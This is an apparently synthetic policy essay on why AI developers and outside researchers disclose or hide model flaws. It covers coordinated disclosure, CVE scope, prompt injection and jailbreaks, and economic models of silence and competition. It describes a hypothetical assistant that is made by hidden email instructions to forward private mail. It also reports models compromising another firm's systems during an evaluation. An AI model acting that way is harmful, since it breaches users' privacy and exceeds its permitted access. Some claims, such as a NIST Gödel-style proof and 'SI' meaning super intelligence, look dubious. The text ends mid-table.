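# Incentives of AI developers and outside researchers to disclose and act on model flaws

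## What a model flaw is and how it gets from discovery to repair

A model flaw is behavior of an AI model that its developer did not intend, or that breaks a safety or security policy the developer has stated or implied. A chatbot that gives instructions its safeguards should block has a flaw, and so does an assistant that leaks its user's private email. Developers find some flaws, before or after release, and academics, security researchers, customers and ordinary users find others. A developer that knows of a flaw can repair the model, withdraw it, warn its users or keep quiet. An outsider who finds a flaw can report it, publish it, sell it or do nothing.

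These choices matter more as companies connect models to email, business systems and other computers. In the summer of 2026, during a security evaluation at OpenAI, the company's models compromised another AI company's systems. Developers soon identified similar events at other firms, which nobody had previously discovered or disclosed, as Matias and Zhang recount in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026).

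### The software background

AI companies took most of their procedures for handling flaws from software security, where the usual practice is coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the software's maker first and keeps the details private while the maker prepares a fix, and the public learns of the flaw afterwards. Coordination centers act as go-betweens. One of them, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, has arranged disclosures since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. Its staff check reports and bring together the affected companies. When a company stops answering, some finders publish on their own; CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* recommends that they send the company a draft first. CERT/CC now also reviews reports of AI flaws and, where the finding warrants it, arranges disclosure with the affected developers, according to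 Carnegie Mellon's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*.

Many finders set a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in Google's and other companies' products, gives a vendor 90 days to fix a bug before publishing the details. If the vendor releases a fix in time, the team allows 30 more days for users to install it. Under a trial rule, the team also publicly names the vendor, the product and the deadline date within about a week of reporting a bug, without describing the bug (Willis, 2025).

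The CVE catalogue (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability a number, so that vendors, customers and scanning tools can all refer to it the same way. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs the catalogue, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is its sole sponsor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. Software companies can become numbering authorities and issue numbers for their own products. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, each authority describes which vulnerabilities it covers. A number identifies a vulnerability but does not show how urgent it is, as speakers stressed at a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July. A separate scoring system, CVSS, rates severity.

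### Flaws, vulnerabilities and incidents

The CVE definition of a vulnerability covers only weaknesses that, when exploited, harm a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A hiring model that marks down applicants from one group may do serious damage without meeting that definition. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) therefore proposed the wider term "flaw" in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, defining it as "unexpected model behavior that is outside of the defined intent and scope" of the design. Intent means the model's stated purpose and expected performance, and scope means the boundaries of its intended operation, including the limitations the developer has listed.

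*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper that presents a shared reporting form, instead defines a flaw as a set of "conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects.

The two definitions agree on most cases but differ over who decides what counts as a flaw. Under the 2024 definition the developer's own documentation decides, so a developer can reduce the number of its flaws by promising less. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a scope statement declaring that a language model has no protections and that prompt injections are therefore not reportable. They partly close this loophole by proposing that scope should widen once a use of the model becomes common. The 2026 definition closes it more firmly, because a developer cannot use its documentation to override an implicit policy. The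 2026 definition is also vaguer, since somebody has to say what the implicit policy was, and Longpre and colleagues concede that defining a reportable flaw involves normative choices that others may dispute. Finders who want a hearing will still prefer it to the 2024 definition, which makes it easier for a developer to reject a report.

An incident is a real event in which a flaw caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. A flaw can exist for years without causing one. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, takes a similarly broad view, covering attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.

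Two common kinds of flaw are jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block, and a universal jailbreak works across many requests. In prompt injection, a model reads material such as a web page or an email and follows instructions hidden in it as if its user had given them. Some security writers use "prompt injection" for any hostile input and call the hidden kind "indirect". The Common Weakness Enumeration, which catalogues software weaknesses by root cause, has an entry for applications that fail to neutralize input when they build a prompt. The entry notes that indirect injection and jailbreaking may have other root causes.

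Whether such flaws belong in the CVE catalogue is disputed. NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also releases models, argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that they mostly do not. In its view, a jailbroken model is still mapping inputs to outputs as models do, and the fault lies with the application that exposed it without access controls or checks on its queries. NVIDIA also argues that a CVE number for one model would add nothing if every model is open to the same class of attack. It allows one possible exception, for a model that somebody has deliberately corrupted through its training data, because the damage is then in a particular file that users can identify and avoid. The argument is good given the catalogue's purpose, but it means that a customer who wants to know whether the model version she relied on last spring had a serious known flaw would find no entry in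 the main public catalogue.

OpenAI, a numbering authority, sets much the same boundary. Its policy (OpenAI, 2025) excludes jailbreaks, false statements by models, and other problems of behavior or content, and directs people who find them to separate channels.

### Why a model flaw is harder to handle than a software bug

People expect models to make mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. Users expect some junk to get through, so a report of a single missed email is nearly worthless to the vendor and may lead at most to a small addition to the training data. Even a report of thousands may change little. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy, repeatable way around the filter, because any spammer could use it. Other outputs are so bad that one occurrence is enough to count as a flaw. Between these extremes, somebody has to decide case by case how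 many errors make a flaw.

The same input can also produce different outputs on different runs. Suppose an assistant gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in 200 attempts. An analyst at the company who tries the question 50 times has about a 78 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong, and might reasonably close the report. If users ask that question a million times a day, about 5,000 of them will get the dangerous answer. A report can also make a flaw look more common than it is, because the finder may have run thousands of attempts and submitted only the worst ones. Often only the developer has the usage data that would show this. Cattell and colleagues point out that vendors can therefore reject valid reports on statistical grounds that no outsider can check.

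Repair is also less certain than in ordinary software, where a programmer who finds the faulty line can usually correct it. An AI developer may have to retrain the model, change its architecture or narrow its stated purpose, and a flaw that is gone from one version can return in the next. It is often cheaper to leave the model alone and add a filter, such as a second model that blocks hate speech the first can still write. The product then behaves well, but the underlying flaw remains and can reappear wherever somebody uses the model without the filter. NIST (2026) has published a mathematical proof, extending the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, in support of continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. If that is right, repair is a continuing expense that a developer has to keep choosing to fund.

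Finally, a hosted model, which runs on the developer's or a partner's computers, can change without notice, and users usually cannot see which version they are using. Once the developer has altered the model, whoever found a flaw can no longer reproduce it and has only saved transcripts as evidence. The model's name may not be enough to trace the flaw. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that Anthropic's model Claude comes in several families, versions and modes and reaches people through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products, while most reporting forms record little more than the model's name.

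### One flaw in six steps

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the life of a software vulnerability into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness and deployment. The sequence also fits model flaws, with some adjustment. In a hypothetical case, a hosted assistant can read its user's email, and hidden instructions in one message cause it to forward private correspondence to a stranger.

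The developer's own testers are best placed to find a flaw, since they can work before release and see the system from the inside. A developer can keep flaws from being found by testing little or by suspending the accounts of outsiders who probe the product. Doing so saves staff time and avoids delay, and nobody can later accuse the company of having known about a flaw it never found.

An outside researcher who finds a flaw must decide whether to report it, and the process can end there if she doesn't. Staying silent spares her the work of writing a report and any quarrel with the company. She might also keep the method for her own use or sell it. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* tells software maintainers to expect finders with mixed motives, and notes that the incentives against reporting sometimes include cash. Some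 researchers also don't know how to report a flaw. Many of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know which reporting channels existed or which one applied to their finding.

If she does report, the company's intake staff can stop her message by ruling it out of scope, passing it to a team that never answers or leaving it in the queue. The email case is easy to stop in these ways because the leak of private data looks like a security matter, but the cause is the model's behavior, which many security programs exclude. Microsoft's bounty program, as Cattell and colleagues described it in 2024, excluded prompt injections unless they reached privileged information belonging to other users. Stopping reports also shortens the queue, which staff have reason to want. Participants in the CVE Program's July forum described a sharp rise in workload, with AI tools producing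 duplicate reports, false positives and invented findings. A company can also keep a valid report to itself when rivals' models probably share the flaw, which leaves those rivals exposed unless the researcher tells each of them.

The developer's analysts next rate the severity of the leak. A low rating can end the process as surely as a rejection, and it frees engineers for other work and spares managers a decision about a product that is earning money. Software companies have a common severity scale, CVSS. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security practitioners' newsletter Resilient Cyber, argues for an equivalent for jailbreaks because companies need to rank problems they will never fully solve. Without one, a researcher who thinks a rating is too low has little recourse beyond publicity.

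Repair or withdrawal is the expensive step, and the developer's managers control it. For the email assistant, they could retrain the model to resist hidden instructions, require the user's approval before it sends a message, switch off email access, or withdraw the whole product. Postponing all of these protects revenue and the release schedule but leaves users at risk. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with agencies in the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, recommends that software suppliers prioritize fixes for risky vulnerabilities over new features. The recommendation isn't binding, and the supplier still judges the risk.

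The last step is telling users, usually through an advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw and what to do about it. Hosted models differ most from ordinary software at this step. When a software maker repairs a bug without mentioning it, which security people call a silent fix, fewer customers install the update, so the repair is less effective. When a developer repairs a hosted model, every user gets the new version without doing anything, whether or not the developer announces it. OpenAI's policy reflects this difference. The company generally assigns CVE numbers to vulnerabilities in software it distributes, but generally not to problems on its own servers. People whose correspondence the assistant forwarded before the repair would still benefit from knowing about the flaw, but by staying silent the developer avoids bad publicity and perhaps claims for damages. It cannot always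 keep the flaw quiet, since the researcher or a coordination center can also publish an advisory. The CISA guide tells suppliers to avoid both silent fixes and blanket non-disclosure agreements, on the grounds that openness shows accountability and strengthens the trust of customers and researchers.

### Hosted and open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, and run the model themselves. Outsiders can therefore study it far more closely than a hosted model. They can inspect its internals, test it as often as their computers allow and rerun an experiment on the same version a year later, without needing an account that someone could suspend. With a hosted model, they see only what the interface returns, while the developer sees the weights, the training data and the record of what users asked. That record is also the best place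 to notice misuse. No one has an equivalent record for an open-weight model running on thousands of private machines, so its developer may be the last to learn of an incident.

Developers have more control over withdrawing a hosted model than an open-weight one. The owner of a hosted model can restrict it or shut it down for everyone, though this cuts off paying customers. The developer of an open-weight model can take down the download page and release a better version, but existing copies keep working, and whoever holds one decides whether to replace it. Businesses that built products on the model will often want the repaired version, so the developer has the same reason to announce the flaw as any other software maker. But people who want to use the flaw will keep the old version, so a 90-day deadline, which is meant to allow time for a repair before the details are published, offers little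 protection against them.

In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that adapted its strategy as it spread itself from one device to the next. Matias and Zhang consider this more worrying than the OpenAI episode of the same summer, and they cite openly available models and agents as a reason for incident reporting independent of the developers. A company that discovers its hosted model being used in an attack can cut off access, but nobody can do that to a model already running on the attacker's own computers.

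## The case that developers' own interests suffice

Some executives and officials expect developers to repair and report serious flaws without any law compelling them, because a company with unsafe models will lose customers, pay damages or suffer an accident of its own. Zuckerberg (2026), the chief executive of Meta, wrote in a post on September 15, 2026 that any lab "that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind" and that labs "face significant liability if their models cause harm". (Alignment here means that a model does what people want it to do.) As an example, he wrote that Meta held back Muse, an AI agent, for several months while making it safer and more secure, without first asking competitors to do the same.

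Jensen Huang, who runs NVIDIA, took the same position that day at a conference in San Francisco. *Sam Altman says world should trust AI firms to keep technology safe* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as saying "We don't need new laws or regulations". Huang regards safety as an "engineering problem" and thinks companies should "take a pause" if they lose confidence in a product. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the same audience "We will get it right", and said firms would "slow down or stop" if they could not keep safety ahead of capabilities.

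Altman supports this case less consistently than Huang does. He had also applauded a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for slower development and government regulation. At the conference he asked for a culture of transparent accident reporting like aviation's, according to the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn (赵, in *Altman：AI行业能够应对安全风险，媒体报道方式令人失望*). But he credited aviation's safety partly to oversight by federal agencies, which Huang says AI can do without.

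The US government has mostly sided with Huang. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) lists its main terms as internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, independent audits, and a board-level committee to review progress. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump left the work to the companies on the grounds that the models are too complex for outsiders to get into easily. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had already "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas in an earlier House task force report. Outside government, *The Joint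 Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the agreement "in many ways a positive step" toward self-regulation but says it leaves other questions open.

### Customers and reputation

Economists have a standard account of why a seller might keep quality high when buyers cannot judge it in advance. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarizes a 1981 model by Klein and Leffler in which buyers pay a price above the seller's cost. Each future sale therefore brings a profit, and a seller who cheats on quality risks losing it.

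Suppose a repair would cost a developer $2 million, and the business customers who would leave if they learned of the flaw are worth $10 million in future profit. If they have a one-in-four chance of finding out, leaving the flaw alone costs the developer $2.5 million on average, so the repair is cheaper. If the chance is one in ten, the expected loss is only $1 million, and leaving the flaw alone is cheaper. Concern for reputation therefore protects users best against flaws that are likely to become known.

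Business customers are the buyers most likely to give developers a commercial reason to disclose and fix flaws. They sign large contracts, many have security staff who can test a product before buying it, and they can often switch to a competitor. A law firm that learned its email assistant had been forwarding clients' letters to strangers would cancel its contract without a regulator's order.

Zuckerberg's version of the argument relies on people not wanting agents "that don't do what they ask". That covers flaws that hurt the user, like the email leak. The argument is weaker for jailbreaks, because someone who persuades a model to help with an attack gets what he asked for, and the people harmed are not Meta's customers. Customers do exert some pressure over jailbreaks, since a company that puts a chatbot on its website will object if visitors can make it produce abuse, but there is no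 reason to expect that pressure to match the harm to everyone else.

AI companies also have reason to improve their poor reputation. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that few people really trust the industry, or the safety advocates who come from inside it. A developer that could show it deserved more trust than its rivals could use that as a selling point. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers that describe how they use models in-house, and with what safeguards, can earn more trust than developers that provide no information. Developers also have reason to reassure policymakers, though partly because laws already require safety reports.

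Some warnings may even be good advertising. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and helped defenders patch their systems. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) recounts that Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing". If Altman was right, disclosure served Anthropic's commercial interests. But the model was dangerous because it was so capable, which made its developer look impressive. The episode is therefore little evidence of whether companies will volunteer embarrassing flaws, such as an assistant that leaks email.

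### Lawsuits, investors and accidents

Herrera (2026) reports in *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry* that Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, told the AI industry to regulate itself or get sued. A legal advocacy group and a law firm have already filed a class action in San Francisco, after OpenAI's models compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. Duball reports that they argue OpenAI cannot use its models' autonomy as an excuse. California has since sued as well.

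The threat of damages gives a company a strong reason to repair any flaw it knows about, because a plaintiff with an internal email describing an unrepaired flaw has a much better case. It is unclear how strong this threat is. Duball notes that liability is hard to assess without concrete rules. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing AI's harms requires "robust legal liability" together with regulation, which suggests he doubts the present law is enough.

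In the United States, companies that sell shares to the public must also tell investors about material risks, and investors can sue over misleading statements. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said that "errors, misalignment, or security exploits may result in real-world consequences". Directors who sign such a document have good reason to ask managers what flaws they know of. Investors learn much less from it, because a general warning that models may misbehave leaves out which models have done so and whether anyone fixed them. The duty therefore encourages companies to repair flaws more than to disclose them, unless a flaw is large enough to affect the company's value.

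A serious accident would also hurt the developer directly, and an accident at one company could damage the whole industry. Ding includes this harm in a mathematical model where a laboratory has verifiable evidence that its AI has a dangerous capability and can warn outsiders, who will then take precautions. The warning may also reveal to a rival that the laboratory is ahead, and the rival may then rush its own research, which raises the risk again. In Ding's numerical example, the laboratory would lose 25 units in an accident, and a warning cuts the probability of one by three percentage points, so the precautions are worth 0.75 units to the laboratory (25 × 0.03). It will warn only if that exceeds the cost of verifying the evidence plus the expected loss from the rival's response.

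Ding proves that if avoiding the accident is the laboratory's only reward, voluntary warnings reduce the risk of an accident, even though they sometimes lead the rival to press on. Because the laboratory pays for the warning, it would not give one that made the accident more likely. This supports trusting developers' own interests, but it concerns only the warnings they choose to give. Ding's numbers imply that only about 4 percent of laboratories with such evidence would give a warning, and Ding notes that a laboratory has too little reason to warn because it ignores losses that fall on others.

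### Why a hosted model is easy to repair quickly

All these motives are stronger when repair is cheap and fast, as it often is for a hosted model. If the developer's records showed the email assistant sending messages to addresses its users had never mentioned, engineers could switch off its ability to send email for every customer that afternoon, leave the rest of the product running, and retrain the model over the following weeks. They could then check the same records to see whether the leak had stopped. By contrast, a carmaker with faulty brakes has to persuade each owner to bring the car in, and it may not hear about the fault until people have crashed.

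Developers can also use the records to learn from a competitor's problems. Amodei said that when one company has an incident, the responsible answer from others is "let's look at our own record" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). After the OpenAI incident became known, developers found similar events at other firms.

A quick repair may only add a filter and leave the flaw in place, and switching off a feature annoys the customers who pay for it. Even so, a developer that can limit the damage in an afternoon needs much less incentive to act than one facing a recall. Its control over the model also lets it make the repair without telling anyone, so whether its interests also favor disclosure has to be argued separately.

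### Why silence might unravel

Hotz and Xiao credit the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom with independently concluding in 1981 that companies have a strong incentive to disclose the quality of their products voluntarily, provided that they can do so verifiably and at negligible cost. This result, usually called unravelling, holds because buyers would take a company's silence as a sign of poor quality.

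Suppose many developers have tested their models for safety and their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Buyers will pay more for a safer model. A developer can publish its score or keep quiet, but it cannot lie. At first, buyers assume that a silent developer has the average score of 50. This undervalues every developer above 50, so those developers publish. The developers still silent score between 0 and 50, so buyers lower their estimate to 25. Developers between 25 and 50 then publish, and the estimate falls to 12.5.

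If the scores of developers who don't publish are spread evenly from 0 to *t*, buyers value their models as if each scored *t*/2, so every developer scoring between *t*/2 and *t* gains by publishing. This halves *t* each round. If *t* starts at 100, only developers scoring below 0.8 are still silent after seven rounds, and the process settles only when *t* reaches 0. Buyers then pay a silent developer only what they would pay for the worst model on the market.

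Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, reaches the same conclusion without the rounds. His seller has a box that could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples and may say "at least six" if that is true. A sensible buyer then concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, the buyer assumes that the box is empty. The result does not depend on competition or reputation. Grossman's seller is a monopolist, and to make the case for hiding bad news as strong as possible, Grossman assumed that the seller would never deal with the same buyers again.

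Grossman also considered qualities that a seller cannot prove. A warranty can inform buyers instead, as long as both sides can see whether the product has failed. Suppose an email leak would cost a customer $1 million. A developer whose assistant has a 1 percent chance of leaking can promise full compensation at an average cost of $10,000 per customer, while one whose assistant has a 10 percent chance would pay an average of $100,000. If a developer refuses to offer full compensation, buyers can infer that it expects to pay out often. In his basic version, Grossman assumes that the buyer cannot affect the chance of failure. This assumption fits AI agents badly, because a customer who gives an assistant access to everything makes a leak more likely.

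### Whether AI models meet the conditions

Unravelling requires claims that buyers can check. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. AI developers make both kinds of claim. An outside tester with access to the model can rerun a published test to check the score, but nobody can check a claim that a model is safe. The audits in the Joint Commitment could make more claims checkable, as could an industry body that tests models before deployment. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body in September 2026.

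The argument is harder to apply to flaws than to scores. A seller can prove that a box holds seven apples by opening it, but a developer that knows of no serious unrepaired flaw cannot easily prove that, so it has no way to set itself apart from a competitor that is hiding three. Even for scores, the argument assumes that companies do not lie. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that the 1981 result holds only where antifraud laws are strong enough to keep sellers truthful, so this argument for leaving companies alone still depends on a law.

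Disclosure must also carry little expense or risk for the developer. Publishing a table of test results costs a large developer almost nothing, but publishing a flaw can invite lawsuits and help attackers. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that without some legal protection, companies may have "strong reasons to suppress information" that would help everyone see risks coming. Fear of a lawsuit therefore gives a company a reason to repair a flaw and also a reason not to mention it. Even moderate drawbacks can prevent disclosure. In the example above, if publishing hurts a developer as much as losing ten points of score would, the process stops at 20, and every developer below that stays silent.

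Buyers must also notice when a developer withholds test results. A bank choosing among three suppliers can ask each for the same results and will notice if one doesn't provide them. Someone who downloads a chatbot to help with homework is unlikely to know which tests exist, let alone which ones the developer left out. This condition is plausible for business customers but not for most consumers, although consumers benefit when a developer fixes a model that both groups use.

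Finally, everyone must know that the developer has the information. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, by Smith, presents the unravelling result alongside a 1985 model by Dye in which buyers are unsure of this. A company with bad news can then pass for one with no news. The condition is reasonable for large developers' general testing, since buyers can assume that they test their models before release and keep records of how people use them. It is much less reasonable for a particular flaw. Customers who have never heard of the email leak have no reason to wonder why the developer hasn't mentioned it, and a developer that tested very little can truthfully say that it didn't know. The developer loses that excuse once an outside finder has sent it a report and can show that the report arrived.

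## The case that competition leads developers to delay and stay silent

People who hold the opposing view also assume that developers follow their own interests, but they stress that much of a flaw's harm falls on others. When an assistant forwards a client's letters to a stranger, the client suffers most of the damage. The developer is harmed only through lost sales, legal costs or embarrassment.

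Suppose a flaw does $10 million of harm a week, and the developer bears 20 percent of it, or $2 million. Withdrawing the model would cost the developer $5 million a week. The developer therefore keeps the model running and saves $3 million a week, even though the flaw does twice as much harm as withdrawal would cost.

Suppose that exposure by a journalist or an outside researcher would raise the developer's share to 60 percent, or $6 million. If *p* is the chance of exposure in a given week, keeping the model running costs the developer an average of 2 + 4*p* million dollars. That exceeds $5 million only when *p* is above 0.75, so a developer that estimates a 50 percent chance of exposure still does better by keeping the model running.

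Waiting can also make it more expensive to withdraw the model. After four weeks the flaw has done $40 million of harm, and the developer has borne $8 million of that. If withdrawal prompted questions that revealed the flaw, the developer's share of the past harm could rise to $24 million, an extra cost of $16 million. A manager who nearly acted in the first week therefore has a stronger reason in the fifth to wait for the next scheduled version and repair the flaw quietly.

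The example leaves out cheaper remedies. If switching off one feature would stop the harm and cost $1 million a week, the developer would do it without any threat of exposure, because the flaw already costs it $2 million. The argument therefore predicts delay mainly for flaws that are expensive to repair and whose victims have little power over the developer.

Insurers could make developers bear more of the harm by charging more to cover unsafe models, but so far they mostly don't. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes the risk from the most advanced AI agents as "largely unpriced", because most of it falls under older policies that do not mention AI.

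### What rivals add

Part of the $5 million weekly loss from withdrawing a model depends on what competitors do. Suppose a rival's model has the same flaw, and $3.5 million of that loss is business that would move to the rival. If both companies withdrew their models, each would lose only the other $1.5 million, which is less than the $2 million the flaw costs it. But a developer that withdraws alone loses the full $5 million, and one that keeps its model online while the other withdraws gains $3.5 million of new business. Each does better by keeping its model online whatever the other does, so both do, and both end up worse off than if they had withdrawn together.

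Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI companies considering whether to slow down. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. Willison (2026) summarizes their concern as intense competitive pressure combined with faster progress.

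Two developers have written this reasoning into their safety policies. Anthropic had promised to reduce the risks from its own models to acceptable levels whether or not competitors did the same. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that Anthropic cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor reported an Anthropic executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

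OpenAI's policy is more guarded. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It promises to first confirm that the risks have really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's. Both policies deal with catastrophic risks, and neither excuses a company from repairing an ordinary flaw. But they show that both companies expect their rivals' conduct to affect how cautious they can be.

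Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) endorses that sentence but little else in the piece. He calls a race for market share and investors' cash "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes", and points out that Anthropic is winning it.

Amodei answers that companies can also compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies almost always took more interest in the practice. Amodei is an interested party, but his account is plausible because AI companies compete hard for staff. This kind of competition depends on job candidates seeing a company's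 practices from outside, so it doesn't extend to flaws the company hasn't disclosed.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. They race if the risk is low and hold back if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last, so the firms may race only because each expects the other to. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its progress until release can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

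Fear of a shared disaster can thus help firms escape the prisoner's dilemma. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the disaster ruins both firms. Most flaws, such as an assistant leaking email, don't threaten that, so this fear gives competitors little reason to hold back.

### Why silence can last

The unravelling argument, in which buyers assume the worst of a company that publishes nothing, fails if buyers can't tell whether the company has anything to publish. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) set out to explain why managers withhold news that would not reduce their company's earnings if released. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu explain in *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) that bad news can stay hidden because nobody can prove that they know nothing.

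Return to the developers whose safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and suppose that one in five has never tested its model. Buyers cannot tell which. The silent developers are now a mixture of untested ones, whose models would average 50, and tested ones with low scores. Let *n* be the untested share and *t* the score that buyers assume for a silent developer. A tested developer publishes only if its score is above *t*, and buyers' assumption is correct on average when

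*n*(50 − *t*) = (1 − *n*)*t*²/200.

When one developer in five is untested (*n* = 0.2), *t* is about 31. Every tested developer whose model scores below 31 stays silent, and buyers treat that model as if it had scored 31. A developer whose model scored 5 therefore gains 26 points by staying silent. The effect shrinks slowly as testing spreads, and *t* is still about 24 when only one developer in ten is untested.

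Polinsky and Shavell (2012) apply the same logic to dangerous products. When disclosure is voluntary and companies are not liable for harm, they publish favorable findings about risk and suppress unfavorable ones. Consumers become suspicious of a silent company, but they buy only somewhat less from it because it may never have investigated the risk.

Organizations can often believably say that they hadn't looked for flaws. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites a finding that fewer than half of organizations, and only 9 percent of small firms, actively monitor the AI systems they use for accuracy, misuse and changes in performance over time. The excuse is less believable from a leading developer, unless the developer claims only that it hadn't looked for a particular flaw.

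Strict liability can remove the advantage of silence, because a company then pays for the harm its product does, however careful it was. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) finds that companies under this rule are indifferent about revealing risks. In the $10 million example, full strict liability would raise the developer's share to 100 percent, and the developer would withdraw the model at once. Under negligence, where a company pays only if it was careless, the paper finds that companies suppress information about risks just as they would with no liability.

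Companies sometimes volunteer bad news. Bertomeu and colleagues found many negative surprises in a sample of managers' earnings forecasts. They explain this by assuming that the cost of disclosure varies between companies in ways outsiders can't see, and may even be negative for some, for instance those that would be penalized for staying quiet. They also prove that companies may disclose everything despite the cost, particularly where very bad outcomes are common. Dye's argument therefore explains how a developer can get away with silence, but it does not show that most developers will stay silent.

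### Why lawyers may discourage written findings

A developer can hide a flaw more safely if nobody has written it down. In an American lawsuit, the plaintiff can demand the defendant's internal documents, but attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and the work product doctrine protects material prepared for litigation. A company that expects to be sued therefore has reason to put its lawyers in charge of investigating what went wrong.

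*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) studied what happens when companies do this after a cyberattack, using interviews with lawyers and specialists in security, risk and insurance. According to FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, lawyers said they "explicitly tried to prevent risk assessment reports that showed significant or ...". That is more troubling than secrecy after an attack, because risk assessments are supposed to help a company fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022) recounts that lawyers also limit and shape what employees and outside consultants write after an attack.

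Court decisions have given lawyers more reason for caution. After a data breach at the law firm Clark Hill, the firm's outside lawyers directed a forensic consultant's investigation, but a court still ordered Clark Hill to hand over the consultant's report. Alston & Bird (2021) explain that the court thought Clark Hill had wanted the consultant's security expertise rather than legal advice. *Privilege Under Pressure* (Dissent, 2025) reports that lawyers at another firm, Greenberg Traurig, now recommend assuming that privilege will not cover communications with a forensic company.

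An AI developer's lawyers could give the same advice about model flaws. An engineer who discovers the email leak might explain it to a manager by phone and leave the cause out of the written record. That weakens a future plaintiff's case and makes it easier for the company to claim it didn't know. But the team building the next version may never learn why the leak happened, and may build in the same flaw. Schwarcz and colleagues, as quoted in The Stack, conclude that such legal concerns often "significantly undermine" companies' ability to learn from attacks and prevent new ones.

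Their study covers ordinary cyberattacks, so applying it to AI developers is an inference. The finding is also largely American. Woods told The Stack that the practice is much less common in Britain, where lawsuits over breaches matter less. AI developers also can't avoid records altogether, because their engineers need test results and logs of model behavior.

### When a warning helps a rival

In Ding's model, competition can also make a laboratory with evidence of a dangerous capability hesitate to warn outsiders, because a rival might respond by accelerating its own research. Dangerous capabilities turn up more often in advanced projects, so a warning suggests that the laboratory is ahead.

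| Symbol | Meaning | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
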